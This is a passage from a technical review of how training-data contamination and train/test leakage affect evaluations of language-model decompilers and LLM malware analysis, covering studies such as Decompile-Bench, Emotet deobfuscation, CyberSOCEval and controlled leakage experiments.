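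*Idioms* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2025) argues that this risk is small because a neural decompiler has to learn how decompiled code corresponds to source code, and the internet contains little decompiled code and even fewer matched pairs. It also points out that general chatbots had done poorly as decompilers, which suggests that having seen the source wasn't enough.

Their argument has weakened as datasets like Decompile-Bench have put millions of matched pairs online. Compiled code also retains enough information to identify its source in many cases. Tan and colleagues trained a search model on a tenth of their pairs and tested it on new binary functions with the names removed. It ranked the correct source first among about 17,000 candidates for 27% of the functions. The rate was 32.5% for unoptimized code and 22.8% at O3. This model had a database to search, so the result doesn't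 show that a language model could do the same from memory. Asjad's refinement experiment, which degrades identifiers, comes closer to testing this.

### Scores on old and new functions

For evaluation, Tan and colleagues translated HumanEval and MBPP into C/C++ by hand. They relied on the convention that developers keep both benchmarks out of training data, but the audits show that this convention is not dependable. They also built a third test set, GitHub2025, with about 60,000 functions from 121 repositories created after the start of 2025.

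They compared two conventional decompilers, Ghidra and IDA, with three language models. LLM4Decompile-End had been trained on ExeBench, and LLM4Decompile-DCBench is the same model after further training on a tenth of Decompile-Bench. The table gives two scores, averaged over the four optimization levels. Edit similarity measures how closely the output matches the source character by character. Embedding similarity compares lists of numbers that another model produces from the two texts.

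| Decompiler | Edit: HumanEval | Edit: MBPP | Edit: GitHub2025 | Embedding: HumanEval | Embedding: MBPP | Embedding: GitHub2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.1 | 39.2 | 19.4 | 43.9 | 41.1 | 34.1 |
| Ghidra | 18.5 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 28.5 | 28.0 | 53.9 |
| IDA | 21.2 | 23.2 | 19.8 | 23.6 | 22.9 | 52.4 |
| LLM4Decompile-End | 38.3 | 40.4 | 21.6 | 43.6 | 41.3 | 56.6 |
| LLM4Decompile-DCBench | 46.2 | 49.3 | 29.5 | 52.8 | 48.5 | 63.0 |

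All three language models score about 17 points lower in edit similarity on GitHub2025 than on HumanEval, while the scores for Ghidra and IDA hardly change. Memorization may not explain the whole drop, because the functions differ in more than age. HumanEval functions are short exercises with conventional names, which a model can often guess from prior knowledge. GitHub2025 functions come from real projects, which use names of their own that nobody could work out from the binary. Ghidra doesn't guess names on either benchmark, so this difference hardly affects its score.

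Real projects also define their own data types. Dramko and colleagues found such types in none of the HumanEval-Decompile functions, 1.9% of the functions in an ExeBench test set, and 53.4% of those in RealType, their own dataset of GitHub code. They trained and tested the same models on ExeBench and on RealType, using training sets of equal size and functions of similar length. The share of outputs whose structure matched the source was 38–42% lower on RealType, in relative terms. They attribute the difference to the project-defined types, although RealType's stricter deduplication may have contributed.

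The choice of metric matters just as much. Ghidra's embedding similarity rises from 28.5 to 53.9 on GitHub2025, even though Ghidra has no training data. A change of test set can therefore move this score by 25 points without contamination. A third measure, whether the decompiled function passes the original's tests, would be more informative, but Tan and colleagues report it only for HumanEval and MBPP.

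Comparing models on the same test set avoids some of these problems. Training on Decompile-Bench raised edit similarity by 7.9 points on HumanEval, 8.9 on MBPP and 7.9 on GitHub2025. If the gain had come mainly from exercise solutions in the new training data, it should have been smaller on GitHub2025. This is modest evidence that the model learned something general, but it doesn't show what the model had already memorized from earlier training.

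### Shared functions in training and test sets

When researchers train their own decompiler, how they split their data into training and test sets determines how much of the test data the model was trained on.

In a hypothetical example, project A builds two programs that share most of their code, and project B is a modified fork of A. Project C is otherwise unrelated but includes the same compression library as A, with the same checksum function. The table shows where copies can still end up on both sides of the split.

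| Method of splitting | A's two programs | A and its fork B | Checksum function in A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each function at random | can overlap | can overlap | can overlap |
| By project | separate | can overlap | can overlap |
| By cluster of near-duplicate projects | separate | separate | can overlap |
| By cluster, then removing matching functions | separate | separate | separate |

Clustering misses the checksum function because it compares whole projects. If A and C each have 10,000 distinct runs of tokens and the library accounts for 500 of them, their Jaccard similarity is 500/19,500, or about 0.026. They would not count as near-duplicates at any reasonable threshold. If A is in the training set and C is in the test set, the model is tested on a function that was in its training data along with the answer.

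Code shared with the training set can make up most of a test, even when no binary is in both sets. *DIRE* (2019) trained a small neural network to restore variable names in decompiled code, using functions from 164,632 binaries, and put all functions from the same binary in the same set. The network restored 85.5% of names in functions whose bodies also appeared in the training set and 35.3% in the rest. The overall score was 74.3%, which implies that about 78% of the tested names were in functions that were also in the training set. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021) found a similar gap for data types, with 89.9% correct in functions that were in the training set and 56.4% in those that weren't.

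Memorization may not account for the whole gap, because widely copied library functions could also be easier to name. *DIRE* defends the overlap as realistic, since analysts often meet programs that contain known libraries. That is a fair point about how useful the tool will be on ordinary software, but the 35.3% is the relevant figure for how well it performs on unfamiliar code.

The checksum problem has a real example in GNU Binutils, a set of programming tools. *How Far Have We Gone in Binary Code Understanding* (2024) points out that two of these tools, ar and nm, share code for processing binary files. The dataset for SymLM, a model that predicts function names, was split by binary, so this code could appear in both the training and test sets. When the same study tested SymLM on other data, its F1 score was 7.72, far below the score originally reported. HexT5, whose dataset had been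 split by project, scored even lower, at 3.28. The study suggests that different GNU projects share naming habits, although both models may have scored poorly because the new data contained a different kind of code.

Dramko and colleagues cite an earlier finding that failing to split by project inflated results for variable names by 200–300%. They combine a split by project with clustering, and treat all the C files in a repository as one document. Even careful splits can leave the same functions in the training and test sets. *Long-Range Indirect Control-Flow Prediction in Stripped Binaries via Dual Virtual Hubs* (2026) split one dataset by software package and still found about 15.9% of the labeled functions in both sets, with an overlap of 13.6% in a second dataset. It addressed this by computing a fingerprint of each function's structure and excluding test items whose fingerprint occurred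 in the training set.

All these methods deal only with data the researchers control. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026), for example, divides 362,647 functions by project before training language models on them. The functions come from ExeBench, which is drawn largely from GitHub. If a language model's pretraining data included GitHub code, it may already have contained projects from both sides of the split.

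### What a release date protects against

A test set made only of new code would solve this problem for any model with an earlier training cutoff. GitHub2025 comes close, but its date applies to the repositories, and a new repository can contain old code. Jahanshahi and Mockus found tens of millions of files in The Stack v2 that had first appeared in a different project.

Tan and colleagues removed folders named "third-party" and "external", as well as submodules, which are links to other repositories. They also filtered out functions defined outside the project. These steps would miss a library in a folder called "vendor", a single pasted file, or an old program that its author first uploaded in 2025. Tan and colleagues don't report searching older code for the 60,000 functions. If 15.9% of the functions were old, matching the overlap in the package-level split, about 9,500 would predate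 the cutoff. This figure is only an illustration, because the two datasets are too different to support an estimate.

One could check whether GitHub2025 contains older code by searching for each of its functions in The Stack v2, whose snapshot dates from September 2023. The search would have to compare individual functions and ignore renaming. Any function with a substantial match would be older than the test set's stated date. A function without a match might still be copied from older code, because The Stack v2 leaves out code under restrictive licenses.

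Choosing less familiar code doesn't replace such a search. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* adds 300 functions from 106 GitHub repositories that had no published tests for individual functions. A model may well have memorized these functions, even though there were no such tests for it to memorize.

The 2025 date also stops protecting against contamination as newer models replace older ones. The crawl behind The Stack v3 ran until August 2025 and could already include many of the GitHub2025 repositories. Claude Opus 5 has a reliable knowledge cutoff of May 2026, more than a year after the start of 2025, so the GitHub2025 code was already public before that cutoff. Tan and colleagues have also published the compiled pairs.

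## Which samples malware evaluations have used

Published tests on real malware have used samples ranging from WannaCry, a worm that made headlines worldwide in 2017, to files that no antivirus product had yet flagged. Recalling training data could help a model far more with WannaCry than with a file that nobody had described. How much it helps also depends on what the tester asks, because write-ups contain the answers to only some questions about a sample.

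### What a write-up can supply

Suppose a tester has a new build of Graywick, the invented password stealer, compiled two years after the 2024 write-up. The write-up still gives the build's family name, most of its behaviors, and most of its technique list, which analysts usually take from MITRE ATT&CK. Much of that list would fit any password stealer, so a model could get it partly right from prior knowledge alone.

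Server addresses are less predictable because criminals change servers often. The addresses in the write-up are correct for the build it describes and any later build that uses the same servers, but a model that answers from memory may give addresses that were correct only in 2024.

The write-up doesn't contain the new build's configuration (the settings its operators chose, such as encryption keys and the current server list). It also doesn't give the new address of the function that creates the scheduled task, because recompiling a program usually moves its functions. To answer these questions from memory, a model would need a description of that exact file. Such descriptions exist for many samples. Analysts quote function addresses in detailed write-ups, and public sandboxes, which run suspicious files and record their behavior, post automatic reports on individual files.

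Some recent trials concentrate on details that are hard to reproduce from published write-ups. Check Point Research used ChatGPT to analyze a fresh sample of XLoader 8.0, a new version of a known family. The work included extracting keys and recovering hidden server domains. Older write-ups could explain how XLoader hides its servers, but they would not list the servers of a later build. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* describes a test by SentinelOne on malware called fast16. SentinelOne graded an annotated disassembly database, in which names and comments are attached to particular places in the file. Such a database would be harder to produce from a remembered write-up than a prose report would be.

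### WannaCry and new files in Google's 2024 trials

In April 2024, Google demonstrated Gemini 1.5 Pro on decompiled code from WannaCry. The worm encrypted files for ransom and spread rapidly in May 2017, until a researcher registered a web domain that its code tried to contact. Copies of the worm shut down if they reached this domain, which became known as the kill switch.

According to Ciudad (2024), the model received two program files of 268 and 231 kilobytes, totaling more than 280,000 tokens. Google Cloud reports that the model analyzed the code in 34 seconds and identified the kill switch. A Google executive recalled in VentureBeat that this had taken seven hours in 2017.

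The WannaCry kill switch had been public for almost seven years when Google tested Gemini, whereas the analysts in 2017 had no write-up to learn from. Gemini could have reached the correct answer by recognizing WannaCry from a few strings and recalling the kill switch, or by analyzing the code, which contains the domain as readable text.

VirusTotal's *Analyzing Malware in Binaries and Executables with AI* (2024) argues that Gemini's reports came from analyzing the code, not from pretraining data about the samples, because the examples included entirely new malware as well as WannaCry. The new malware is good evidence that Gemini could analyze unfamiliar code. But Gemini may still have used pretraining data about WannaCry, so the results on new malware don't establish how it reached its answer there.

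Google's next trial used much less familiar samples. Quintero, Berry and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Malware Analysis with Gemini 1.5 Flash*, drew 1,000 Windows programs and libraries at random from the files arriving at VirusTotal. They gave a smaller model the decompiled code and none of VirusTotal's other information. One file that no scanner had flagged was a keylogger, a program that records keystrokes. The model identified the file's purpose and gave the IP address and port where the keylogger sent its data. Probably no one had already published that address.

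Quintero and colleagues give examples of the 1,000 analyses but don't report how many were correct. They also don't discuss contamination. Random selection makes a famous sample unlikely, although a file can be older than its first-seen date or belong to a well-described family. Their article describes six of the files and gives their hashes, and later models may have trained on it.

### Addresses hidden in Emotet scripts

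An academic study from the same month did score answers that were specific to each file. Emotet spread through malicious Office documents that ran a script in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language. Each script contained an average of 6.6 web addresses and tried them in turn until one delivered the main program. The attackers had split the addresses into fragments and surrounded them with useless code.

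Patsakis, Casino and Lykousas (2024), in *Assessing LLMs in Malicious Code Deobfuscation of Real-world Malware Campaigns*, gave four models 2,000 of these scripts and asked them to extract the addresses. The prompt explained the usual tricks for hiding them. GPT-4 recovered 69.56% of the full addresses, Gemini Pro 36.84%, Code Llama 22.13% and Mixtral 11.59%. When only the domain had to be right, the scores rose to 88.78%, 54.14%, 35.56% and 30.28%, respectively.

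Material about Emotet was public well before these models appeared. In *Analysing the fall 2020 Emotet campaign*, Patsakis and Chrysanthou (2020) explained how the scripts worked and printed a decoded one with eight addresses. Some of their samples came from public feeds. A model could have learned the method and a few addresses from such a write-up. But the 2,000 scripts contained 2,869 different addresses on 2,512 domains, most of them on ordinary websites that the attackers had broken into. Memorizing a large share of these would have been much harder than memorizing the WannaCry kill switch.

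The errors also look more like decoding mistakes than failures of recall. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro both returned one domain without the last three letters before ".com", which a model that remembered the domain would probably have included. In other cases, training seems to have hurt the results, because models filled gaps with familiar names. Gemini Pro returned YouTube and Facebook, and Code Llama returned a generic WordPress address that Patsakis and colleagues attribute to its training. The number of invented domains ranged from 1,013 for GPT-4 to 9,415 for Mixtral.

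Patsakis and colleagues raise concerns about the unclear origins of training data, but they didn't test whether the models remembered any of the addresses. They did re-obfuscate some decoded scripts with a different tool, and all four models recovered the strings. That tool leaves the addresses easy to read, so the result is weak evidence of skill. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026) has since broadened this kind of test from a single Emotet campaign to three scripting languages and four types of indicator.

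### CyberSOCEval's sandbox reports

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested models on sandbox reports instead of code. The team, from Meta and CrowdStrike, chose public samples common in attacks on businesses using Windows. These samples included ransomware, password stealers, the remote-access tool Remcos, and programs that disable or evade security software. The researchers ran each sample in CrowdStrike's sandbox on a 32-bit Windows 7 machine. A Llama model then wrote questions from the reports, another model pass checked the questions, and security experts reviewed and edited every one.

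The evaluation has 609 multiple-choice questions, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct option and no others. Scores ranged from about 23% to 34%, while random guessing would score between 0.6% and 4.3%, depending on the guessing strategy. Cyber Security News quotes a lower range, 15% to 28%, from before a software bug was corrected.

Deason and colleagues don't give the samples' dates. Since they chose common malware, write-ups of the families probably existed, and public sandboxes may already have had reports on some of the same files. The questions were new, so no earlier write-up contained the answer key.

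The models' input also included much of the information that a write-up could have supplied. Even the shortened version of each report keeps fields for the malware family, antivirus detections and ATT&CK techniques, so remembering the family name helps little in this test. But a model can use the name to recall whatever else it has learned about the family, without having to recognize the sample from its behavior.

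The low scores limit how much memory can have contributed, because the part of the score S that comes from memory, m·q in the earlier formula, can't exceed S. For the best model, memory therefore supplied correct answers to between zero and about 34% of the questions.

Shortening the reports made no significant difference to scores, which Deason and colleagues take as a sign that models rely on only part of the data. Similarly, in *CT0* (2026), which reused 478 of the questions, dropping half the report's fields changed one model's score from 20.7% to 20.1%. Both results could also occur if a model can answer some questions without the report. For example, Deason and colleagues print a simplified question about which Windows function best indicates a common attack technique, and a textbook would be enough to answer it.

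Asking the questions without the reports would help settle this, but Deason and colleagues don't describe such a test. In a similar test on a public incident-investigation exercise, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points with no access to the data, compared with 14.6% for Claude Fable 5.

The second part of *CyberSOCEval* asks 588 questions about 45 published threat reports, which the models are given as input. Models scored about 43% to 53% when given images of the pages, and 5 to 10 points more when given extracted text. The questions require inference, so models often answered incorrectly even with the report provided. Partly remembering a report from training would presumably help less than having it.

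One question in that part depended on a picture of malicious QR codes. All six models answered it correctly when given the page images, but only OpenAI's o3 did when given the text alone. o3 may have inferred the answer from the surrounding text, guessed it or remembered the report, and one question isn't enough to tell which.

Deason and colleagues do not discuss contamination from write-ups, but they warn that Llama models may have an advantage on questions that Llama models wrote. Contamination is a greater concern for newer models because the test's documentation, Meta's *Malware Analysis*, gives the public GitHub address of the data. *CT0*, published about a year after the benchmark, reports scores ranging from 17.2% to 25.7%. These scores show no obvious inflation, but they cover only a few models.

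### Old backdoors and new malware

In *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, Chawla and Prasad (2026) asked a model whether the programs in two sets of Windows programs were malicious. The model received Ghidra's decompiled code and some static analysis (information extracted without running the file). Yes-or-no questions like this are the easiest to answer from memory, because the model only has to recognize the malware family.

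The older set comes from the data for a 2018 textbook, which used files obtained from VirusTotal in 2017. All its malicious files are backdoors, programs that give an attacker remote access. The newer set contains 120 malicious files from 49 families, which Chawla and Prasad downloaded from the public repository MalwareBazaar in 2025. Google gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model they tested, so many of these files probably appeared later. But several of the families, including AsyncRAT and Agent Tesla, had been written about for years.

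Gemini detected 74.4% of the old malware and about 59% of the new. The margin of error on this 15-point gap is wide, at about ±10 points, because the new set is small. If both sets were equally hard and Gemini detected every file it had memorized, it would have to have memorized about 37% of the old malicious files to produce that gap.

The old and new sets differed in difficulty, though, and in the kinds of malware they contained. Chawla and Prasad also tested XGBoost, a conventional classifier they trained on the old collection and not on any write-ups. Its detection rate fell from 100% on the old samples to 88.3% on the new ones. (They report its accuracy on the new set as 74.3%, but their counts give 87.8%.) Part of the drop in detection may have occurred because XGBoost was trained on the old collection, so the drop isn't a clean measure of difficulty either.

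After fine-tuning on 200 files from the old set, Gemini detected 84.2% of the new malware, while its false alarms rose only from four to six out of 28 harmless files. The new malware evidently contained signs of malice that the original model had failed to use. A low score on new malware can therefore reflect poor judgment about evidence in the code, as well as a lack of memorized samples.

Models didn't always do well on samples that had long been public. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 85% of the old malware, but also 79% of the harmless programs in the same collection. This seems to reflect a tendency to call most programs malicious rather than memory of individual files. Chawla and Prasad attribute the decline on newer samples to changes in malware and don't discuss contamination.

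Public collections can also contain incorrect labels. In *LLM-driven Malware Analysis across Code Representations*, Folkertsma (2026) used a language model to check 1,000 labels from SBAN, a public dataset of malicious and harmless code. The model flagged about 59% of them as incorrect. If those labels are in fact wrong, a model that remembered the correct answer for one of those files from its training data would be marked wrong, so contamination could lower its score.

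### An analyst's own samples

In the trial that G DATA published in March 2026, when the models were tested on malware from the analyst's own reports, they made mistakes about network indicators, persistence locations (the places that let malware survive a reboot) and the relations between files. Malware reports normally include these details, so the models either hadn't memorized the reports or failed to use what they had memorized.

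One sample was an Office document that the analyst had already examined. GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both needed help to find the address of the attack's next stage. Sonnet searched the extracted files for web addresses and found none, because the malicious code assembles the address as it runs. After the analyst suggested emulation, which executes code in a simulated environment, Sonnet got the address from the file rather than from memory.

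One model also found a detail that could not have come from the analyst's own report. A year earlier, the analyst had studied a malicious application with about ten thousand files and missed a leftover debugging path that contained a project name. The model found this path in one of the configuration files. On another sample, GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.6 each wrote a working decryption script in 30 minutes, a task that had taken the analyst six hours.

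A script is easier to check than a report because the analyst can run it on the sample. The analyst warns that the script could still print a server address instead of extracting one, which running it on a second build with different servers would expose. When models could see VirusTotal results, they tended to base their verdicts on what the scanners had found instead of on the code.

G DATA gives no overall score and doesn't discuss whether the models had trained on the earlier reports.

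### Exposure compared

The table lists results roughly in order of how easily public descriptions could have influenced them, starting with the most easily influenced. This order does not prove that any model used its memory.

| Test | Samples and age | Earlier public descriptions | What the model received | Result | Position on contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry demonstration (VirusTotal) | 2017 worm, tested in 2024 | Very many, including the kill switch | Decompiled code | Kill switch found, no score | Argues that reports rest on code analysis |
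| Old set (Chawla and Prasad) | Backdoors collected in 2017, years before the cutoff | Labeled files public with a textbook | Decompiled code, static analysis | 74.4% detected by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Silent |
| Analyst's trial (G DATA) | Mostly undated, some already reported on | The analyst's own reports | Files and analysis tools | No score | Silent |
| *CyberSOCEval* (Deason and colleagues) | Common Windows malware, undated | Likely for the families, none for the questions | Sandbox reports, including family names | 23–34% correct | Silent on write-ups, warns of bias toward Llama |
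| New set (Chawla and Prasad) | 120 files from 2025, many probably after the cutoff | Likely for many families | Decompiled code, static analysis | About 59% detected by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Silent |
| Emotet scripts (Patsakis and colleagues) | 2,000 scripts, undated, campaign described in 2020 | Method and some addresses | Obfuscated scripts | 69.56% of full addresses from GPT-4 | Notes opaque training data, no memory test |
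| Random VirusTotal files (Quintero and colleagues) | 1,000 incoming files in 2024 | Probably few | Decompiled code only | No score | Silent |

Among the numerical scores, Gemini's 74.4% on the 2017 backdoors is the most exposed to contamination, because the files and their labels had been public for years and recognizing a family was enough for a correct verdict. GPT-4's 69.56% on Emotet is probably the least exposed. The campaign was well known, but each answer required an exact address from a particular script. The exposure of the 59% score on newer malware is harder to judge. The files were less likely to be in the training data, but a model that recognized a familiar family could still answer correctly.

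## What leaked test data does to scores

None of the malware trials controlled what the models had learned in training, so their scores can't show how much memorization contributed. Researchers can measure that contribution by adding test items to one model's training data and comparing its scores with those of a model that never saw them. The main experiments of this kind cover vulnerability detection, programming, mathematics and general knowledge, not malware.

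### Leakage in security papers

*Chasing Shadows*, the closest work to malware analysis, surveys 72 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 and 2024 at eight leading security and software engineering conferences. Two reviewers read each paper and judged whether test data had leaked into the model's training. They marked leakage as present in 15 papers, partly present in 5 and likely in 27, a total of 47 papers (65.2%). The survey also gives a figure of 57%, without a breakdown. Only ten of the 47 papers discuss the problem.

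"Likely" means that the test data was probably online before the training cutoff of a model trained on much of the web. For those 27 papers, nobody found the test items in the training data. The reviewers also found leakage hard to judge. Agreement between their independent ratings was 0.28 for leakage and averaged 0.55 across the survey's nine pitfalls, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled disagreements by discussion. The 65.2% is therefore an estimate of the share of papers exposed to leakage. None of the survey's six topics is malware analysis.

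### Leaking part of a test set

The same researchers then measured how leaked test data affects scores on Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, three collections of functions labeled as vulnerable or not. For each collection, they took CodeT5+, a code model with 220 million parameters, fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 60% of the functions, and tested it on another 20%. They repeated this five times, adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and then all of the test set to the training data. Leaking 20% of the test set raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score kept rising in a nearly straight line as they leaked more.

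The earlier formula for the gain from memory, m·(q − a), explains most of the straight line, because the researchers graded each model on leaked and unleaked functions together. With q = 1 and a = 0.6, leaking 20% adds 0.08 and leaking 40% adds 0.16. The formula is approximate here because F1 isn't a simple average over items. The experiment shows that scores rise in proportion to the share of the test a model has memorized. It doesn't show how many exposures memorization takes, because every leaked function appeared ten times, once in each pass over the data.

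These conditions strongly favored memorization. With 20% of the test set leaked, one in 16 training examples was a test item. Each included the label the model had to predict, and the model was tested right after training. By contrast, a 2,000-token write-up that appears once among 15 trillion training tokens is about one part in 7.5 billion of the data. It is also in a different format from the test, and the model may process trillions of other tokens afterward. A 0.08 gain from leaking 20% of a test set during fine-tuning therefore doesn't predict the gain when 20% of a malware test has write-ups online.

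Fine-tuning on leaked items can also raise a score with relatively little data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and six mathematics and science benchmarks. Training on 15,000 clean examples gave an average score of 42.5%. Training on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of each benchmark gave 53.3%, even though the total number of examples was slightly smaller. Training on 1.2 million clean examples gave a higher average of 61.2%.

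### How many copies a model needs

Pretraining experiments more closely resemble what happens to a write-up on the web. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch and scattered questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks through the training text. Some questions appeared 4 times, others up to 144 times, and 10,000 never appeared. They measured the gain from contamination as the difference in accuracy between the repeated questions and the ones left out.

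The score gain from leaked test data depends on how much other text the model trains on. The Chinchilla rule, a common yardstick, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Many recent models train on ten or more times that amount. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a model of about 1 billion parameters, trained on seven times the recommended amount. The table compares the results.

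| Model | Training text, relative to the Chinchilla rule | Gain from 4 copies | Gain from 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters (Bordt and colleagues) | 1× | 5.9 points | 54.2 points |
| 1.6 billion parameters (Bordt and colleagues) | 1× | 15.6 points | 43.3 points |
| OLMo-2-1B (*Train Once, Answer All*) | 7× | about 1 point | 19 points |

In the first experiment, the larger of the two models gained more from 4 copies. It gained less from 144 copies, but only because it started from a higher score and both models ended near 95%.

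Further training can also erase much of the gain from leaked test data. Bordt and colleagues added four copies of four benchmarks to the training of OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, at an intermediate point. Its accuracy on them rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. In a small model, even questions repeated 144 times eventually lost their advantage when the later text was new, but kept part of it when training went back over the same 100 million tokens. Copies spread evenly through training had a stronger effect than copies bunched near the beginning or the end. Copies of a write-up that many sites repost would probably be spread out in this way.

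The number of copies needed to raise scores also depends on the kind of answer the test requires. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test to the pretraining data of models with up to 344 million parameters. The models had to write out a solution instead of choosing one. Up to ten copies made almost no difference, but at about 100 copies the scores jumped close to the maximum. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

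In a multiple-choice test, even a faint memory can make the right option slightly more likely than the others, but writing a long solution requires the model to produce many correct tokens in a row. Similarly, a weak memory of a malware family could help a model give a yes-or-no verdict even if it is too weak to help the model write a detailed report.

A small gain right after pretraining can understate the effect of leaked test data, because further training can widen it. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), Kocyigit and Yildirim trained existing models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on another 25 billion tokens, adding five copies of a mathematics test and a programming test early in the run. By the end of the run, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. But after further training on similar problems, with no test items included, the contaminated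 models led by more than 2 points in nearly every case, and by up to 4. Supervised fine-tuning widened the gap only on the leaked tests. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, also produced smaller gains on related tests that hadn't leaked, so part of its effect may be real skill.

### LeakScale

A model can solve a mathematics problem through skill, memory or both. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) ruled out skill by creating 2,048 tasks with arbitrary answers. In each task, a model must complete a database query or a short Python program with one of four values. Each task includes a meaningless key, and a private list links each key to the correct value, so a model that hasn't learned the list can only guess.

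For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change a model's behavior. One adapter trained on the answers to half of the tasks, and the other trained on the rest. Every task therefore has one score from an adapter that trained on its answer and one from an adapter that didn't, so a difference between the two can't be due to the leaked tasks being easier. The training data contained 32 copies of each answer in each of two formats.

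Singh also tested two altered versions of every task, one with new wording and one with a different database layout or programming interface. Both kept the original answer key. The table shows accuracy on the original tasks and the gain from leakage on all three versions.

| Model | Task type | Accuracy without leak | Accuracy with leak | Gain, original (points) | Gain, reworded (points) | Gain, restructured (points) |
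|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

The gains are statistically clear but small for answers that appeared 64 times. The models scored about what a test-taker would by knowing 4% to 14% of the answers and guessing the rest. The size of the effect depends on Singh's settings, including an adapter scale of 0.28 to 0.44. Singh notes that the result applies to deliberate exposure after pretraining and doesn't estimate the effect of ordinary web data.

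Rewording removed the gain in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment but hardly changed it in *LeakScale*. The key in *LeakScale* probably explains much of the difference, because it stayed the same when the wording changed and still pointed to the answer. In the invented Graywick malware, the phrase "copper lantern nine" could act as a similar key even if someone rewrote much of the code around it.

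### Memory without reconstruction

*Chasing Shadows* also tested whether seven existing models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, had memorized PrimeVul, which comes from well-known open-source projects. For each of 100 commits (recorded changes to a project's code), the models received the project's name, the commit's identifier and the first half of the programmer's message, and had to produce the full message. The study repeated the test with 100 functions, giving the models the first half of each.

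No model completed any message or function, even when an overlap of 75% of the words counted as a match. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 full commit messages, in case its safety training was suppressing memorized text, did not change this. The researchers also searched for the projects' web addresses in the Common Crawl snapshots listed as training data for GPT-3 and found none. *Chasing Shadows* calls this strong evidence that leakage is unlikely in this case.

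The lack of matches is good evidence that the models couldn't reproduce much of this text when asked in this way. With none in 100 attempts, the true match rate for a given model is probably below 3%. The search of Common Crawl is weaker evidence because it covers only the old snapshots used for GPT-3. It provides little information about the other models or about code datasets collected from GitHub.

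In the PrimeVul test, however, a model only has to label a function as vulnerable or not, and it can remember the label without remembering the code. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of producing each token correctly and can't recover from a mistake. It would produce a one-token label correctly 98% of the time but a 200-token passage only about 2% of the time. Results from Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that recall of long passages is easily disrupted. In their largest model, trained on 316 copies of the test, adding randomness to the choice of tokens cut accuracy by about 45% on short solutions and by nearly 100% on solutions of about 400 tokens.

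A model may also have learned the answer from a different document. It might remember Graywick's three behaviors from a news summary but fail to complete any sentence of the original write-up. Statistical memory tests, which examine the probabilities a model assigns to a text, can pick up weaker traces than reconstruction, but they also have to be run on the document the model learned the answer from.

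### Rankings and absolute scores

Contamination that raises every model's score equally does not change their ranking. Xiao and Cheng (2026) examined existing results for 47 public models on four general benchmarks in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They ranked the models on the original questions and again on paraphrases, which should help a model less if it memorized the original wording. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only 3 of 188 model-benchmark pairs showed signs of unusual contamination on both the paraphrases and a set of newly written questions.

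Xiao and Cheng checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. On a mathematics benchmark, two of these fell 17 and 10 places when the questions were paraphrased, so the method can detect strong contamination in a single model. But it missed models trained on the paraphrases themselves, and Xiao and Cheng acknowledge that it can't detect contamination that affects all models equally. One would expect matching rankings if all 47 models were equally contaminated, but also if none were. The match is therefore good evidence about the order of those models, which date from about 2024, but no evidence about how much contamination inflated their scores.

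Leaked test data can inflate models' scores without changing their ranking. If four models would score 40%, 45%, 50% and 55% without memorized test data, and memorization adds 20 points to each, their order stays the same but every score is 20 points too high. The ranking is enough for someone choosing among the four models, but a security team deciding whether the best one can analyze new malware without supervision also needs to know how well it performs without memorization.

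Newer models may not be so evenly contaminated. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models before post-training) on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a science test, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

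When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last. The best of the other three, Hy3-preview-Base, fell only from 79.9 to 78.6. This adjustment is harsh because it assumes a model would have failed every item it had memorized. If all four models could have earned two-thirds of the lost credit without having memorized the items, ERNIE would still be first, with about 79.6 against 79.4 for Hy3. The results show contamination can differ greatly between models, but they don't establish which of the four is best.

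### Conditions for malware tests

These results apply to malware only if the model can see an identifying feature in the sample, as it could see the key in every *LeakScale* task. A sample that hides its strings until it runs gives the model much less to recognize.

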